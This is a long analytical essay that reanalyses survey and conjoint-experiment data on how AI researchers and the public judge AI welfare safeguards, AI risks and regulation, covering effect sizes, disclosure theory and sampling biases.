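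The paper doesn't report an interaction, which would test whether the arms had different effects on AI researchers and the public. The model appears to have left it out. The analysis had 1,182 scored answers and 1,178 residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of answers minus the number of quantities the model estimated. That leaves four quantities, enough for a baseline, one difference between groups and two differences between arms. Allowing the arms to have different effects in each group would take six. If so, the analysis estimated one shared effect for each arm, assuming that safeguards affect AI researchers and the public equally.

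The published averages and standard deviations are enough for a rough version of the missing test of whether the groups reacted in the same way. It gives an F of about 2.3 and a p-value of about 0.10, so the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The effect of safeguards versus none was 0.19 points larger among AI researchers, with a standard error of 0.17. A survey of this size can't reliably distinguish a difference that small from zero.

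Support among AI researchers and US adults differed by only 0.10 points in the no-safeguards arm, but by 0.48 in the control arm, the largest gap. Compared with the control arm, reading that the project had no safeguards lowered support by 1.12 points among AI researchers and 0.74 among US adults. The difference of 0.38 has an interval from 0.03 to 0.73, which barely excludes zero. It is also one of three such differences, and was singled out only after the results were known. The result is suggestive enough to test in a new sample, but too fragile to rely on.

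### The arm that left safeguards out

Including the control arm changes how much support safeguards appear to win for a project. Comparing only the two arms that mention safeguards would suggest that they win a lot.

| Difference in average support | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards minus none | 1.14 (0.89 to 1.39) | 0.95 (0.72 to 1.18) |
| Nothing said minus none | 1.12 (0.86 to 1.38) | 0.74 (0.51 to 0.97) |
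| Safeguards minus nothing said | 0.02 (−0.23 to 0.27) | 0.21 (−0.03 to 0.45) |

Among AI researchers, nearly all of the gap in support came from being told that the company had no safeguards, which lowered support by more than a point. Being told that it had safeguards raised support by only 0.02 points. The pattern was weaker among the public. About three-quarters of the gap came from the stated absence of safeguards, and the remaining 0.21 points could be either a modest effect of having safeguards or noise.

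The paper describes this last comparison as "no difference", which is a little too strong. The results in both groups are compatible with a real gain of a quarter of a point, and the public's results are compatible even with a gain of 0.4. With standard errors of 0.12 to 0.13, the survey could reliably detect gains of about 0.35 points in either group alone, so it could well have missed one of 0.2. The results do rule out, in both groups, that announcing safeguards helps a project as much as announcing their absence hurts it. If the two effects had been equally strong, the control average would have fallen midway between the other two, at −0.03 for AI researchers and −0.22 for the public. The actual control averages were +0.52 and +0.04.

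People also had room to move up the scale. Among AI researchers in the control arm, 22% had already chosen strong support, the highest answer, but about 70% had chosen a lower one.

People in the control arm were not told whether this particular company had safeguards, but they may already have had the idea of safeguards in mind. The questionnaire lists the vignette after a set of 14 statements about governing AI systems with subjective experience, three of which concern safeguards that developers might implement. Each respondent saw a random seven of the 14. If respondents met the questions in that order, about 90% of them, including people in the control arm, had read at least one of the three safeguard statements shortly before the vignette. That makes it harder to argue that AI researchers in the control arm supported the project only because safeguards had never occurred to them.

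### Why did saying nothing cost so little?

Perhaps respondents took it for granted that the company had safeguards. A small model shows how firmly they would have had to believe it. Suppose that people in the control arm think there is a probability *q* that the company has safeguards, and that their support is the corresponding mixture of how they would feel in the other two arms:

$$\text{control} = q \times \text{safeguards} + (1 - q) \times \text{none}$$

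For AI researchers this gives

$$q = \frac{0.52 - (-0.60)}{0.54 - (-0.60)} = \frac{1.12}{1.14} \approx 0.98$$

and for the public, 0.74 / 0.95, or about 0.78. On this account, AI researchers answered as if they were 98% sure that the company protected its model from pain. Sampling error leaves a good deal of slack, but even the low end of the range is about three-quarters for AI researchers and a bit over half for the public.

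Default assumptions probably aren't the whole explanation, because 98% is a lot of confidence to place in a precaution that nobody has mentioned. AI welfare was hardly a standard concern in the industry. When Dreksler and colleagues published their results in 2025, they could point to "at least one leading AI company" that was beginning to assess the welfare of its models, and people who publish at AI conferences would know better than most how unusual this was. However, the scenario is set ten years ahead, and respondents might expect practices to catch up by then. It also asks them to imagine being an employee who has talked to the engineers and looked into the matter, and people naturally think well of a company they imagine working for.

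Another possibility is that bad news simply weighs more than good news. A traveller who learns that a hotel has no fire exit will think much worse of it, while one who learns that it has a fire exit will hardly think better of it. For the public, the stated absence moved support about three and a half times as far as the stated presence did. (The same ratio for AI researchers would be over 50, but the bottom of that fraction is so close to zero that the number is meaningless.)

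The hotel example also shows why this explanation is hard to separate from the previous one. Everyone expects a hotel to have fire exits, so they learn nothing new when told it has them. People who were 50% sure the company had safeguards and gave bad news several times the weight of good news could produce the same control average as people who were 80% sure and weighed both equally. The survey can't distinguish these cases because it didn't ask people in the control arm how likely they thought it was that the company had safeguards.

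Hearing that a project had no safeguards may also have lowered people's opinion of the company as a whole, which is the problem of information equivalence again. People might learn less about the company from hearing that it has safeguards, if they expect any decent company to take basic precautions.

Both sentences about safeguards also mention negative or painful experiences, which the control text doesn't. Participants in the safeguards arm read about a problem and a remedy together, and the two may cancel out, while those in the no-safeguards arm read only about the problem.

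This can also be put into numbers, at the price of an assumption. Suppose the mention of pain shifts support by *m* in both arms, and that having safeguards then adds exactly as much support, *r*, as lacking them takes away. For AI researchers,

$$m + r = 0.02, \qquad m - r = -1.12$$

which gives an *r* of 0.57 and an *m* of −0.55. For the public, *r* is about 0.48 and *m* about −0.27. Under this account safeguards are worth roughly half a point to both groups, and the announcement looks useless only because it reminds people of something unpleasant.

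One detail in the AI researchers' answers fits this idea. Average support was almost identical in the control and safeguards arms, but with safeguards, fewer researchers strongly opposed the project (4% against 8%) or strongly supported it (15% against 22%), and more mildly supported it. This pattern would appear if the safeguards sentence reassured some opponents and made some enthusiasts more cautious. Neither difference is significant on its own, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

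One reason for doubt is that every respondent had already read a definition of subjective experience that gave pleasure and pain as examples, and could reread it by hovering over the term. Even people in the control arm had therefore been prompted to think about pain.

An emphasis on pain also seems to make people more sceptical that AI systems will have such experiences. In an earlier part of the survey, 24% of US adults said that AI would never have subjective experience, but 47% said it would never have experiences such as happiness or suffering. In the later, separate experiments, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that a suffering AI system would exist by 2100 was 40%, compared with 70% for one with subjective experience. If the mention of pain in the vignette had the same effect, some respondents would have taken the model's experience less seriously, and the project should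 have lost less support. How much this matters is uncertain, because respondents were told what they had come to believe and weren't asked to agree with it.

All of these explanations fit the six averages. Each group supplies only two independent differences between arms, and at least four factors could have produced them, so the averages cannot determine which explanation is right. An arm that mentioned the possibility of pain without saying whether the company had safeguards would isolate the effect of mentioning pain.

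### Should silence count as bad news?

Economists have argued that saying nothing should be as damaging as admitting the worst. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can withhold information about a product, and showed that in equilibrium buyers expect whatever he withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached a similar conclusion the same year in a paper on warranties and the disclosure of product quality.

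Suppose an auditor has graded the safeguards of many AI companies from 0 to 100, with the grades evenly spread, and each company can publish its grade or keep quiet but can't fake it. If all of them kept quiet, an outsider would guess 50 for each, so every company with a grade above 50 would do better by publishing. Once those companies have published, the quiet ones average 25, so every quiet company above 25 has a reason to publish too. This continues until only companies at the very bottom have nothing to gain by publishing. An outsider who follows this reasoning will treat silence as a grade of about zero.

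When a company either has safeguards or doesn't, people can interpret its silence in one step of reasoning. Companies that have safeguards will prove it, so a company that says nothing has none. If respondents had reasoned this way, the control arm, which was told nothing about safeguards, would have had the same averages as the no-safeguards arm, −0.60 among AI researchers and −0.70 among the public. The actual control averages were more than a point higher among AI researchers and about three-quarters of a point higher among the public.

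This can't fairly be counted as a refutation, because the theory concerns someone who has the information, could easily prove it, and chooses not to. Here the survey designers left the sentence out of the vignette. No company was refusing to answer, and respondents had no reason to suspect a motive.

Even a real seller's silence can be only weak evidence that a product is bad. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test of a product is sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows that the product is bad can then keep quiet and pass for one who has learned nothing. The same could happen with safeguards. Suppose half of all companies have them, but only a quarter of those can prove it. The silent companies are then the three-eighths of all companies that have safeguards but can't prove it and the half that have none, so an outsider should put the chance that a silent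 company has safeguards at 43%, not far below the original 50%. If three-quarters could prove it, the chance would fall to 20%.

In both cases, saying nothing about safeguards gives people no reason to think they are more likely. At best, it leaves their beliefs unchanged. So if AI researchers in the control arm really were 98% sure of safeguards, they must have been that sure before the survey.

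Laboratory evidence suggests that people are too trusting when information is withheld, even when they have reason for suspicion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, whereas the theory predicts that all but those with the very worst news will disclose. Many receivers also departed from the theory, as they weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average.

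The survey result is loosely similar to the result of this experiment. Only the laboratory receivers faced a sender who could gain by hiding something. But in both studies, participants never found out whether their assumptions were right, such as a survey respondent's assumption that the imaginary company had safeguards. Outside a survey, people would usually learn that a developer had no welfare safeguards only if an employee, a journalist or a regulator revealed it, which might take years.

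If people reacted to real developers as they did to this vignette, a developer with welfare safeguards would gain little support by announcing them, and one without would have a reason to avoid the subject. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A blunter remedy would require every developer to state whether it has such safeguards. Going by the averages in this experiment, that would do little to raise support for developers that have them, but it could lower support for the others by about a point among AI researchers and three-quarters of a point among the public.

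## Why might AI researchers and the public judge the same project differently?

In the 2024 vignette, US adults rated the project 0.29 points lower on average than AI researchers did. The two groups might have different expectations of AI, have different sympathies, or stand to lose different amounts if the work stopped. The same people answered dozens of other questions about AI systems with subjective experience, and their answers are evidence against some of these explanations.

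### Whether to build, and whether to take precautions

US adults and AI researchers disagreed sharply about whether AI systems with subjective experience should exist. When Dreksler and colleagues presented the statement that developers should never build them, 41% of US adults agreed and 31% disagreed, while 17% of AI researchers agreed and 59% disagreed. The table compares this with nine other statements. About 380 US adults and 260 AI researchers saw each one. The last column is the US adults' average rating minus the AI researchers', with ratings from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

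| Statement about AI with subjective experience | US adults: agree / disagree | AI researchers: agree / disagree | Gap in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build it | 41% / 31% | 17% / 59% | +0.90 |
| Developers should actively avoid building it | 44% / 26% | 27% / 52% | +0.75 |
| Governments should ban it | 31% / 41% | 15% / 66% | +0.78 |
| Governments should discourage it | 41% / 27% | 24% / 55% | +0.83 |
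| Governments should regulate now | 66% / 17% | 41% / 40% | +0.90 |
| Governments should regulate only once it exists or soon will | 40% / 38% | 38% / 43% | +0.11 |
| Governments should never regulate it | 13% / 70% | 11% / 78% | +0.18 |
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 85% / 4% | 68% / 20% | +0.64 |
| Developers should implement safeguards only once it exists or soon will | 60% / 28% | 50% / 39% | +0.45 |
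| Developers should never implement safeguards | 6% / 80% | 11% / 77% | −0.19 |

The three gaps smaller than 0.2 are not statistically significant after Dreksler and colleagues' correction for multiple comparisons. The other seven are.

AI researchers and the public lean in opposite directions on whether developers should build these systems, but they lean the same way on safeguards. Both groups reject the idea of never having safeguards, by almost identical margins. They also differ less on having safeguards now (0.64 points) than on banning, discouraging or avoiding the technology (0.75 to 0.90 points).

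But that last comparison is weaker than it looks, because 62% of US adults strongly agreed with safeguards now, so their average had little room to rise and their answers varied less than usual. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation gives 0.60 for safeguards now and between 0.58 and 0.69 for the first five statements in the table. The groups therefore agree that safeguards are needed, but they differ about as much on how urgent safeguards are as they do on bans.

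On regulation, too, AI researchers seem to disagree with each other and with the public mostly about timing. Only 41% of AI researchers wanted governments to regulate now, but another 38% preferred to wait until such systems exist or soon will. Together these make about 80%, close to the 78% who rejected the idea of never regulating. Different random subsets of researchers saw each statement, so the similar totals don't show that the same individuals held both views.

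The safeguards statements didn't say who was at risk. On another question, similar shares of US adults (43%) and AI researchers (46%) agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for the systems' own sake. Since 85% of US adults wanted safeguards now, at least about 42% wanted them without agreeing with this. Many of these people were presumably thinking of harm to humans, which the welfare safeguards in the vignette do nothing to prevent.

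### Expectations and sympathies

AI researchers and the public made similar forecasts, so different forecasts don't readily explain why they might judge the same project differently. When asked for the year by which an AI system with subjective experience would be 50% likely to exist, both groups gave a median answer of 2050. Dreksler and colleagues also fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the groups' median forecasts (p = 0.38).

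On average, US adults put the chance that such systems would never exist at 37%, compared with 29% among AI researchers. The public's greater scepticism seems an unlikely reason for wanting a ban. Respondents' own forecasts should also have mattered less in the vignette, where they were given the facts to assume about the model.

US adults and AI researchers also held similar views on moral consideration for AI systems. When people rated how much having subjective experience contributes to deserving moral consideration, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal), both groups averaged 2.65. On average, US adults needed to be 62% confident that a system has subjective experience before they would grant it some moral consideration, and AI researchers needed to be 60% confident. Moral views this similar are unlikely to explain a large disagreement about bans.

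### Danger and benefit

Perceived danger is a better explanation for the difference. Among US adults, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. The two groups' average responses differed by 0.47 points.

That probably isn't enough to explain the whole disagreement about building such systems. If *r* is the correlation within each group between seeing danger and wanting developers never to build, then the part of the 0.90-point gap that perceived danger can statistically account for is roughly

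$$0.47 \times r \times \frac{1.32}{1.21}$$

where 1.32 and 1.21 are the standard deviations of the two answers. Even a perfect correlation gives only 0.51 points, or a bit over half of the gap. A correlation of 0.5, which would be high for two single survey questions, gives 0.26. The gap in the vignette is smaller, and there the same correlation could account for most of it, about 0.24 of the 0.29 points. The raw data could test this, because everyone was meant to answer the vignette and about half of the respondents saw the danger statement.

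This calculation relies on the danger statement, which isn't an especially good measure of what people fear because it compares AI with and without subjective experience. Someone who thinks all advanced AI is dangerous, whether or not it is conscious, could disagree with the statement and still want to stop the project.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys on views of AI in general, which the Pew Research Center ran in 2024. One, in August, covered 5,410 US adults recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. The other, between August and October, covered 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, on subjects that included business, policy and ethics as well as technical research.

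The increased use of AI in daily life made 47% of the experts more excited than concerned and 15% more concerned than excited. Among US adults, 11% were more excited and 51% more concerned. Respondents could also say they felt both equally. The experts were far more likely to think that AI would benefit them personally (76% against 24%) and that it would have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years (56% against 17%).

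Yet the two groups share several specific worries. In McClain and colleagues' chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), 70% of the experts and 66% of US adults are extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group are that concerned about biased decisions. The large gaps are over jobs (25% of experts against 56% of US adults) and the loss of human connection (37% against 57%).

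A much larger survey of researchers found a similar pattern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers in 92 countries who had recently published AI papers. They answered in June and July 2024, weeks after the vignette experiment. The team reused questions from a 2023 poll of the UK public to compare researchers' answers with the public's.

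Both groups picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms. But 36% of the UK public said they did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. Similarly, 28% of the public and 9% of the researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The comparison is rough because the survey of researchers was global and the survey of the public covered only the UK, although O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences when they looked at UK researchers separately.

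Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped people by the risks and benefits they perceived. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public.

This suggests that the groups may disagree less about AI's risks than about what they would lose by not building it. Someone who sees large risks and large benefits has a reason to want the project to continue with precautions, while someone who sees the same risks but hardly any benefit has more reason to oppose it. Both could demand safeguards while disagreeing about bans, which is roughly what the May 2024 survey found.

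That survey barely covered benefits. The closest item was a statement that AI systems with subjective experience would be able to behave more morally towards humanity. US adults were slightly more likely to agree than AI researchers, but the difference was not significant. The benefits explanation therefore assumes that attitudes to AI in general carry over to an unusual kind of AI. That seems reasonable, because the question was about the "overall project" and the vignette described the model as the company's largest, but the published averages are not enough to test it.

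### The odd result on regulation

Pew found that the experts and the public were almost equally worried about lax regulation, even though the experts were far keener on AI. About 60% of US adults and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Excluding people who were unsure, the figure was roughly 70% in both groups. In the May 2024 survey, by contrast, AI researchers were 24 percentage points less likely than the public to want regulation now.

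Differences between the questions could explain this. Pew asked about AI that people already use. Dreksler and colleagues asked about immediately regulating AI with subjective experience, when the median researcher put the chance that any existed at 1% and the median US adult put it at 5%. A person can think that governments are too slow to regulate hiring software and still see no urgency in regulating AI with subjective experience.

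The samples also differ. Pew's list included people who study the social and ethical side of AI, and they may be more favourable to regulation than authors at technical machine-learning conferences. Pew's experts also all lived in the United States. Any of these differences could be responsible, and the two surveys aren't comparable enough to tell which.

### Is it their jobs, or what they know?

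AI researchers earn their living from AI, or hope to. Many of them would lose a research programme under a ban, while a requirement for safeguards might even create work. Professional interest would therefore explain why they resist bans much more than safeguards.

Loyalty to an employer can't explain the gap between AI researchers and the public, because only 17.5% of Dreksler and colleagues' sample worked in industry. Even if all of those researchers had strongly disagreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, the rest would have had to average about −0.42 to produce the group's overall average of −0.70. That is still 0.62 points below the public's +0.20, so most of the gap must come from researchers outside industry.

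Researchers in industry do hold some different opinions from other researchers. They were more likely to tell O’Donovan and colleagues that the public worries too much about AI risks, and in Pew's sample they had more confidence in companies than university experts did. But other answers don't follow commercial interest. O’Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their text or images. Among researchers in industry, 43% chose that option, close to the 47% in universities. Of the UK public, 37% chose it and a quarter answered "don't know". Two-thirds of all the researchers also thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts.

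University researchers also have an indirect interest in AI's success. They need grants, students and a field to work in, and people tend to think well of whatever they have spent ten years learning to do. None of these surveys can separate that interest from an honest belief that AI is useful, since people who believe in AI are more likely to make a career of it. Pew's question about personal benefit has the same problem, because an AI expert who expects to gain from AI may be thinking of better medicine or of a salary.

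Technical knowledge is also hard to separate from working as an AI researcher. The two groups do seem to understand the technology differently, or at least to picture it differently. Among US adults, 68% thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to match a skilled human therapist, and 61% thought so of a judge, compared with 43% and 33% of AI researchers. People who think that such abilities require subjective experience may imagine a model that has it as unusually capable and human-like, and find it more alarming. A researcher who thinks that ability doesn't depend on experience could see the same model as an ordinary product with a strange extra property.

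AI researchers may attribute the difference to the public's ignorance of AI's risks. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in universities, firms and the public sector agreed at similar levels that most people do not understand the potential risks of AI, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. But in the same survey, the public and the researchers chose the same three leading harms, which is a reason to doubt that the public misunderstands the risks.

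It would help to compare people who know about AI but don't work in it with people who have neither knowledge of AI nor work experience in it. Dreksler and colleagues' questionnaire asked US adults whether they had formal education or work experience relating to AI, so their data might allow a small comparison of this kind. Familiarity is easier to examine. 54% of the AI researchers used generative AI at least once a day, compared with 19% of the US adults. The team reports exploratory regressions on AI use, age, gender, politics and religiosity in the paper's supplement but doesn't discuss them in the main text.

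### Who was in the samples?

Some of the gap could reflect where respondents come from rather than their work. The public respondents all lived in the United States, but only 45% of the AI researchers lived in North America and only 15% were born there. A third lived in Europe and 18% in Asia. An American and a German may think of quite different governments when they read that "governments" should ban something.

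Pew's experts all lived in the United States, yet they were 36 percentage points more likely than US adults to be more excited than concerned about AI, so country of residence can't explain that gap. It could still explain the gap on regulation, which was large in the international sample and almost absent in the American one. A breakdown of the May 2024 answers by researchers' country would be more convincing than any comparison between the two surveys.

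Men made up 85% of the AI researchers and 48% of the US adults, and men tend to be more positive about AI. In Pew's surveys, 15% of men and 7% of women in the public were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 53% of men and 30% of women among the experts. Female experts were twice as likely as men in the public to be more excited than concerned. If the public were all men, the 36-point gap between experts and the public would shrink by only about 4 points. Sex could explain more of the difference in the vignette, where the gap was much smaller.

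If anything, political views might have been expected to make the AI researchers want regulation sooner than the public, rather than later. About 70% of the researchers placed themselves left of the midpoint on a left–right scale, compared with 44% of the US adults. In Pew's survey of the public, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to worry that regulation would not go far enough (64% against 55%). However, "left" may not mean the same thing to researchers in Asia or Europe.

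The hardest problem to resolve is that the researchers who replied may differ from those who didn't. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%, little better than the vignette survey's 6.2%. With so few replies, the answers alone rule out almost nothing about what the other researchers think. Of those who replied, 17% agreed that AI with subjective experience should never be built. For researchers as a whole to match the public, more than 40% of those who didn't reply would have to agree.

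That would be a surprisingly large difference, especially since the invitation didn't reveal the specific topic. Unlike Dreksler and colleagues, O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, so the two surveys may have attracted somewhat different people. Both still suggest that researchers are more favourable to AI than the public. But enthusiasts could be more willing to answer any survey about AI, paid or unpaid, so agreement between the surveys doesn't rule out a shared bias. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection in theirs, and Pew treats its expert results as representative only of the experts who responded. The US adults in the vignette survey had also volunteered for an online panel, and quotas for age and politics don't remove that self-selection.

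### The people who build frontier models

These findings cover people who publish AI papers, who are a different group from the staff of frontier developers. Dreksler and colleagues' sample included 94 people from industry, about 30 for each version of the vignette, but an industry job could mean improving a supermarket's delivery routes. Even if all 94 had worked at frontier developers, a comparison between two versions would have a standard error of nearly 0.3 points, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

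Inferring the views of AI company staff from those of other researchers would be risky. Staff have more at stake financially, which might make them more favourable to such a project, but they also know more about how their companies behave when a deadline is close. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying researchers who develop frontier systems. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that this kind of work may get harder as AI research moves into companies with an interest in secrecy. Employees would also need to imagine much less of the vignette's scenario than other respondents, and would perhaps have more reason to worry about who might see their answers.

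## What do people choose when safety competes with other aims?

In the 2024 vignette, as in most polls, respondents could approve of safeguards without giving anything up. Conjoint experiments come closer to showing what people would give up for safeguards, because choosing one option can mean losing something the other offers.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg had 14,239 people choose between proposals for regulating AI. Some proposals aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, others technological innovation in AI. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 adults in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and education. When one proposal in a pair aimed at safety and the other at innovation, respondents chose safety about 61% of the time. Direct polling gives similar figures. In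 YouGov's *European political monthly: where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*, 55–73% of people in each of seven EU countries put effective regulation ahead of encouraging development.

### One choice, step by step

Each respondent judged three pairs of proposals about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare, with the topics in random order. Suppose policing comes first. The respondent reads that police forces increasingly use AI to detect and predict crime, for example through facial recognition in public spaces. Some people see this as a way to improve efficiency and security, while others worry about bias, over-policing and privacy. The respondent then says how much AI in policing will affect them personally, and whether for better or worse. After that comes a table like this one:

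| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| The rules would come from | technology firms | government authorities |
| The rules would apply at the | national level | international level |

Respondents choose between two proposals, then rate each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Someone who wants safety first, government control and international rules can't have all three.

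The published averages are enough to estimate how people would resolve this. The AMCE of safety was 12.5 percentage points, so respondents chose about 56.3% of the safety proposals they saw and 43.7% of the innovation proposals. But some pairs offered two safety proposals, and in those pairs exactly half of the safety proposals had to lose. The software never paired identical proposals, which left three pairs in seven with a shared purpose and four in seven with different ones. If *p* is the share of people who choose safety when the purposes differ, then

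$$0.563 = \tfrac{3}{7} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{4}{7} \times p$$

and *p* is 0.61. In the pair above, the safety proposal has both of its other features against it, because respondents on average leaned towards government authorities and international rules. Each of those preferences is worth about 2.5 points here, so about 56% of people would still choose Proposal 1.

Respondents also favored whichever proposal was listed first. They chose it 56% of the time, whatever it contained, which gave it an advantage of 11.6 points over the second, nearly as large as the effect of safety. In this pair, the safety proposal would be chosen about 62% of the time if listed first and about half the time if listed second. Because the order was random, this advantage does not bias the estimates, and Lundgren and Tallberg note that advantages of this size are common in paired conjoint experiments. It still suggests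 that many respondents had no firm preference between the proposals they saw.

Careless answers might have diluted the measured effect of safety. The small print of a question about news sources told people to tick only radio and TikTok, and 39% didn't. If those people had also chosen between proposals at random, the effect of safety among everyone else would have been about 21 points rather than 12.5. But the effect was only slightly stronger among people who passed the check, so most of those who failed it must have read enough of the proposals to respond to them.

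People put safety first when they had to choose, but on average they also mildly supported innovation-first rules. Putting safety rather than innovation first raised a proposal's rating by 0.22 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.19 to 0.25). The regression results imply average ratings of about 4.8 for the best combination (safety, government, international) and about 4.5 for the worst (innovation, firms, national), both on the supportive side of the midpoint, 4.

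### Countries and uses

The table shows how much each feature changes the chance that respondents choose a proposal, in percentage points. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Safety rather than innovation | Firms rather than government | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | +12.5 (11.6 to 13.4) | −2.9 (−3.8 to −1.9) | +2.9 (2.1 to 3.8) |
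| Workplace | +12.1 (10.7 to 13.6) | −0.6 (−1.9 to 0.8) | +2.2 (0.8 to 3.5) |
| Policing | +11.8 (10.4 to 13.1) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.2) | +1.6 (0.2 to 2.9) |
| Warfare | +13.7 (12.3 to 15.0) | −3.4 (−4.9 to −2.0) | +5.0 (3.7 to 6.4) |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 (19.8 to 24.7) | −5.2 (−8.2 to −2.2) | +3.4 (0.5 to 6.2) |
| Germany | +21.0 (19.6 to 22.4) | −5.7 (−7.2 to −4.2) | +4.2 (2.9 to 5.5) |
| United States | +16.8 (15.3 to 18.3) | −2.8 (−4.3 to −1.3) | +0.4 (−0.9 to 1.7) |
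| South Africa | +14.2 (10.8 to 17.6) | +3.0 (−0.6 to 6.5) | +7.0 (3.9 to 10.1) |
| Brazil | +9.3 (7.5 to 11.1) | +2.6 (0.8 to 4.4) | +4.6 (3.0 to 6.2) |
| India | +3.0 (−0.2 to 6.2) | −1.6 (−4.7 to 1.5) | +5.4 (2.6 to 8.2) |
| China | +1.3 (−0.2 to 2.7) | −10.5 (−11.9 to −9.0) | −4.0 (−5.4 to −2.7) |

The preference for safety varies much more by country than by what the AI is used for. It hardly changes even between uses with dangers as different as those of an automated call centre and an attack drone. When the two options in a pair have different purposes, about 69% of British respondents would choose safety, compared with 65% of American, 53% of Indian and 51% of Chinese respondents.

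The headline figure of 12.5 points therefore depends on which countries took part and how they are weighted. Each country's sample was roughly the same size, so Germany influences the average about as much as India does. If countries were weighted by population, the effect of safety would be only about 5 points.

Inattention might explain part of the weak result in India, where 53% of respondents failed the attention check, but it can't explain the result in China, which had the second-highest pass rate. Chinese respondents also had the strongest preferences about who should write the rules and agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 out of 7, yet they had little or no preference for safety as the purpose of regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries with large AI industries and more recent economic development may place more value on growth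 through technology. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

The Indian estimate is also imprecise. Only 5% of the Indian sample had little education, so the analysis gives some respondents 17 times the average weight to correct for this. By a standard approximation, the 2,060 Indian respondents provide about as much information as 300 equally weighted respondents. Without the weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both India and China. But the unweighted Indian sample consists mostly of people with higher education, so the more precise estimate describes a less representative group.

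### Is it a preference for safety, or a view of what regulation is for?

People who saw AI as a risk to society, thought its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly favored safety more strongly than others did. Lundgren and Tallberg measured these attitudes before respondents saw the proposals on each topic, so the choices on that topic can't have caused those attitudes. This supports the interpretation that people who fear AI want protection from it.

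But the proposals were about the purpose of regulation, and many people think regulation exists to keep them safe. Someone who badly wants new medicines may still think that a medicines regulator should worry about side effects and leave the discoveries to scientists. That person would pick the safety proposal without giving up any innovation. The experiment can't distinguish this from a willingness to accept slower progress, because no proposal specified how much innovation would suffer.

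The purpose also had only two versions, with no control arm like the vignette's. Some of the 12.5 points could therefore come from dislike of regulation that promotes the industry rather than from the appeal of safety. To make the comparison fair, every topic opened with benefits and risks described at similar length, and the labels used neutral wording. This helps with understanding but doesn't make up for the missing control arm.

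These problems matter for the paper's claim that current policy is out of line with public preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American approach, which they describe as national, market-led and focused on innovation, to be the least consistent with what people want, including people in the United States. That is correct within the experiment, where the regression results imply that Americans would choose safety-first rules set by government about 60% of the time and innovation-first rules set by firms about 40% of the time, averaged over the rival proposals. But a real American policy would come with claims about jobs, military strength and China, which the proposals did not include.

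### Who should write the rules?

Respondents cared much less about who regulates than about the purpose of regulation, and their modest preference for governments over firms varied with the order in which they saw the topics. In the published tests of topic order, governments' advantage was only about half a point in the first topic, about 4.6 points in the second and 3.5 in the third. The effect of safety stayed between about 12 and 14 points across all three.

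Conjoint methods rely on the assumption that earlier tasks do not affect later answers, and this result violates it. People may form a view about self-regulation by comparing several examples of it, which would make their later answers more considered. Or they may grow tired and fall back on a simple rule. Either way, a survey on only one topic could easily have found no preference.

A safety purpose raised support almost as much when technology firms would write the rules as when governments would. The difference was 1.3 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.8. Adding a three-way interaction to the analysis raises the estimate to 2.3 points for national rules, which is statistically significant but still small beside the effect of safety itself. If respondents had thought firms' safety rules were worthless, the difference should have been much larger. They might have believed that firms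 would pursue safety, or they might have judged each row of the table separately. Even people with high confidence in technology companies slightly preferred government rules, although by less than people with low confidence did.

An exploratory analysis compared elites, defined as people with higher education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with people who had none of these. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among elites, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points larger.

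This gap resembles the one between AI researchers and the public, but it may partly reflect differences between countries. High incomes, relative to each country's own scale, were much more common in the Indian and Chinese samples (48% and 35%) than in the German, British and American ones (about 13%). Elites in the pooled data therefore probably come disproportionately from India and China, the two countries with the weakest preference for safety. The published results don't mention whether the analysis adjusted for country. If it didn't, the 8.5-point gap may exaggerate the difference between rich and poor people in the same country.

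### Which algorithm would you ban?

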